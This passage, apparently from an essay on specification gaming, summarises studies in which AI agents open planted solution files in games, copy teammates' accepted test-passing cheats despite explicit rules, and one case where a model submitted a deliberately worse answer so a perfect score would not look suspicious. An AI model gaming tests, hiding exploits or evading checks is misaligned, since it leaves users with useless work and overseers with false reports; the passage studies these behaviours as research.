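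If someone changed which events in Space Invaders earned points, the Brute would search again and settle on a different run. But it would have to play the new game to do so, because it can't learn about the scoring change from a document.

### Exploits planted in games

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) measured exploitation by planting opportunities for it. The agents played text games such as Wordle, in which the player guesses a hidden word, and could access a set of files. In some games, one file contained the solution. In others, the files revealed an opponent's instructions or a bug in the game's code. Software recorded when an agent used one of these.

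Twelve models played 21 games, with five series of three games each. On average, the models used a planted exploit in 17.2 percent of the series. Rates varied widely between models. gpt-5.4 never opened a hidden solution, while grok-4.1-fast did so in 56.3 percent of the relevant series.

The researchers describe the fault in opening the solution as "retrieving rather than computing the answer". That description fits stored test answers very well but fits the Brute less well, since the Brute retrieves moves it found by playing.

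This method makes the behaviour easy to count, but it doesn't show why an agent opened a file. An agent that looks through a folder out of thoroughness gets the same mark as one hunting for the answer. A separate experiment with five models comes closer to testing whether agents knew what was intended. Some agents received only the rules of the game, others were also told to follow the rules, and a third group was explicitly told not to hack. The hack rate fell with each step for all the models, but some hacking remained even under the explicit ban. Some agents in the first group may not have realized that the files were off limits, but that can't explain the hacking under the ban, at least if those agents took in their instructions.

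### Copying a cheat that passed

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, which worked on problems from *ImpossibleBench*. Vaid explicitly instructed every agent not to write special cases for the test inputs, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. Code that used a general formula counted as honest, even if the formula happened to fit the tests.

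Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled this code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

The agents had the same written rule throughout, so different instructions can't explain this. Vaid argues that they treated acceptance as permission. In one experiment, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another, agents working alone saw no example of cheating, only a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of these agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group with an empty record and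 no such sentence.

Permission can't be the whole explanation, because a 68 percent copying rate is still high after an audit. The agents could also find working code in the record, when every honest attempt had failed. Similarly, a driver who sees everyone else speeding still knows the speed limit, but has learned that speeding is possible on this road and that nobody seems to mind.

Reminding the agents of the rule helped much less once the system had accepted a cheat. When an honest teammate posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20 percent of the agents cheated if the record didn't label the cheat, and 82 percent did if it labelled the cheat as accepted. Adding a note that the test was faulty reduced copying from 95 to 81 percent for gpt-5.6-luna and from 86 to 44 percent for the older gpt-4.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where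 it could have copied an accepted cheat.

"Cheating" is a fair word for what most of these agents did, because the rule was in their instructions and they could read it. It's less clear that they all understood that they were breaking a rule that still applied.

### Is only knowing violation gaming?

None of the four questions used earlier to judge evolved circuits and other optimizers was about what the optimizer knew. Someone could object that this knowledge is essential, because people game a system by understanding its purpose and using its rules against that purpose. On this view, the late version of o3 that broke its promise was gaming its grader, while the Brute was only searching.

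The experiments give this view some support, because knowledge affects what an agent does next. Clearer instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the short problems, and permission changed what Llama learned from an exploit. An agent that knows its exploit is unwanted can also hide it, which the Brute could not do. Højmark and colleagues recount a case from Anthropic's testing in which a model got hold of the correct answers but submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

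Knowledge isn't enough for a charge of cheating, though. BenchJack deliberately looked for ways to exploit benchmarks, but its developers had asked it to.

Making knowledge a requirement for specification gaming would also exclude the boat in CoastRunners and the robot arm that flipped a block over, which are among the cases people coined the term to describe. The verdict would then depend on what the optimizer knew, which is hard to establish even for models that can answer questions. If a model returned stored test answers because it had misunderstood its instructions, we would have to say it hadn't gamed the tests, even though its user would be left with the same useless code.

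Defenders of the wider definition can reply that an exploit does the same harm to the outcome even if the optimizer doesn't know what was intended. A researcher who took the Brute's score in Asterix as a sign of general competence would be just as mistaken whether or not the program had meant to mislead anyone. That is true of the one score, but the optimizer's knowledge may matter once someone tries to block the exploit. Sticky actions permanently stopped the Brute's exploit because it had no other way to score well. Rogero reports that language-model agents often look for another route when one is blocked. Some of that comes from greater ability rather than knowledge, but an agent that understands what the block is for is better placed to get around it.

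It makes more sense to judge specification gaming and cheating separately than to choose between these views. The Brute didn't cheat, because cheating depends on what an agent knew and had permission to do. But its ignorance doesn't stop its run from being specification gaming, which depends on the objective and the intended outcome.
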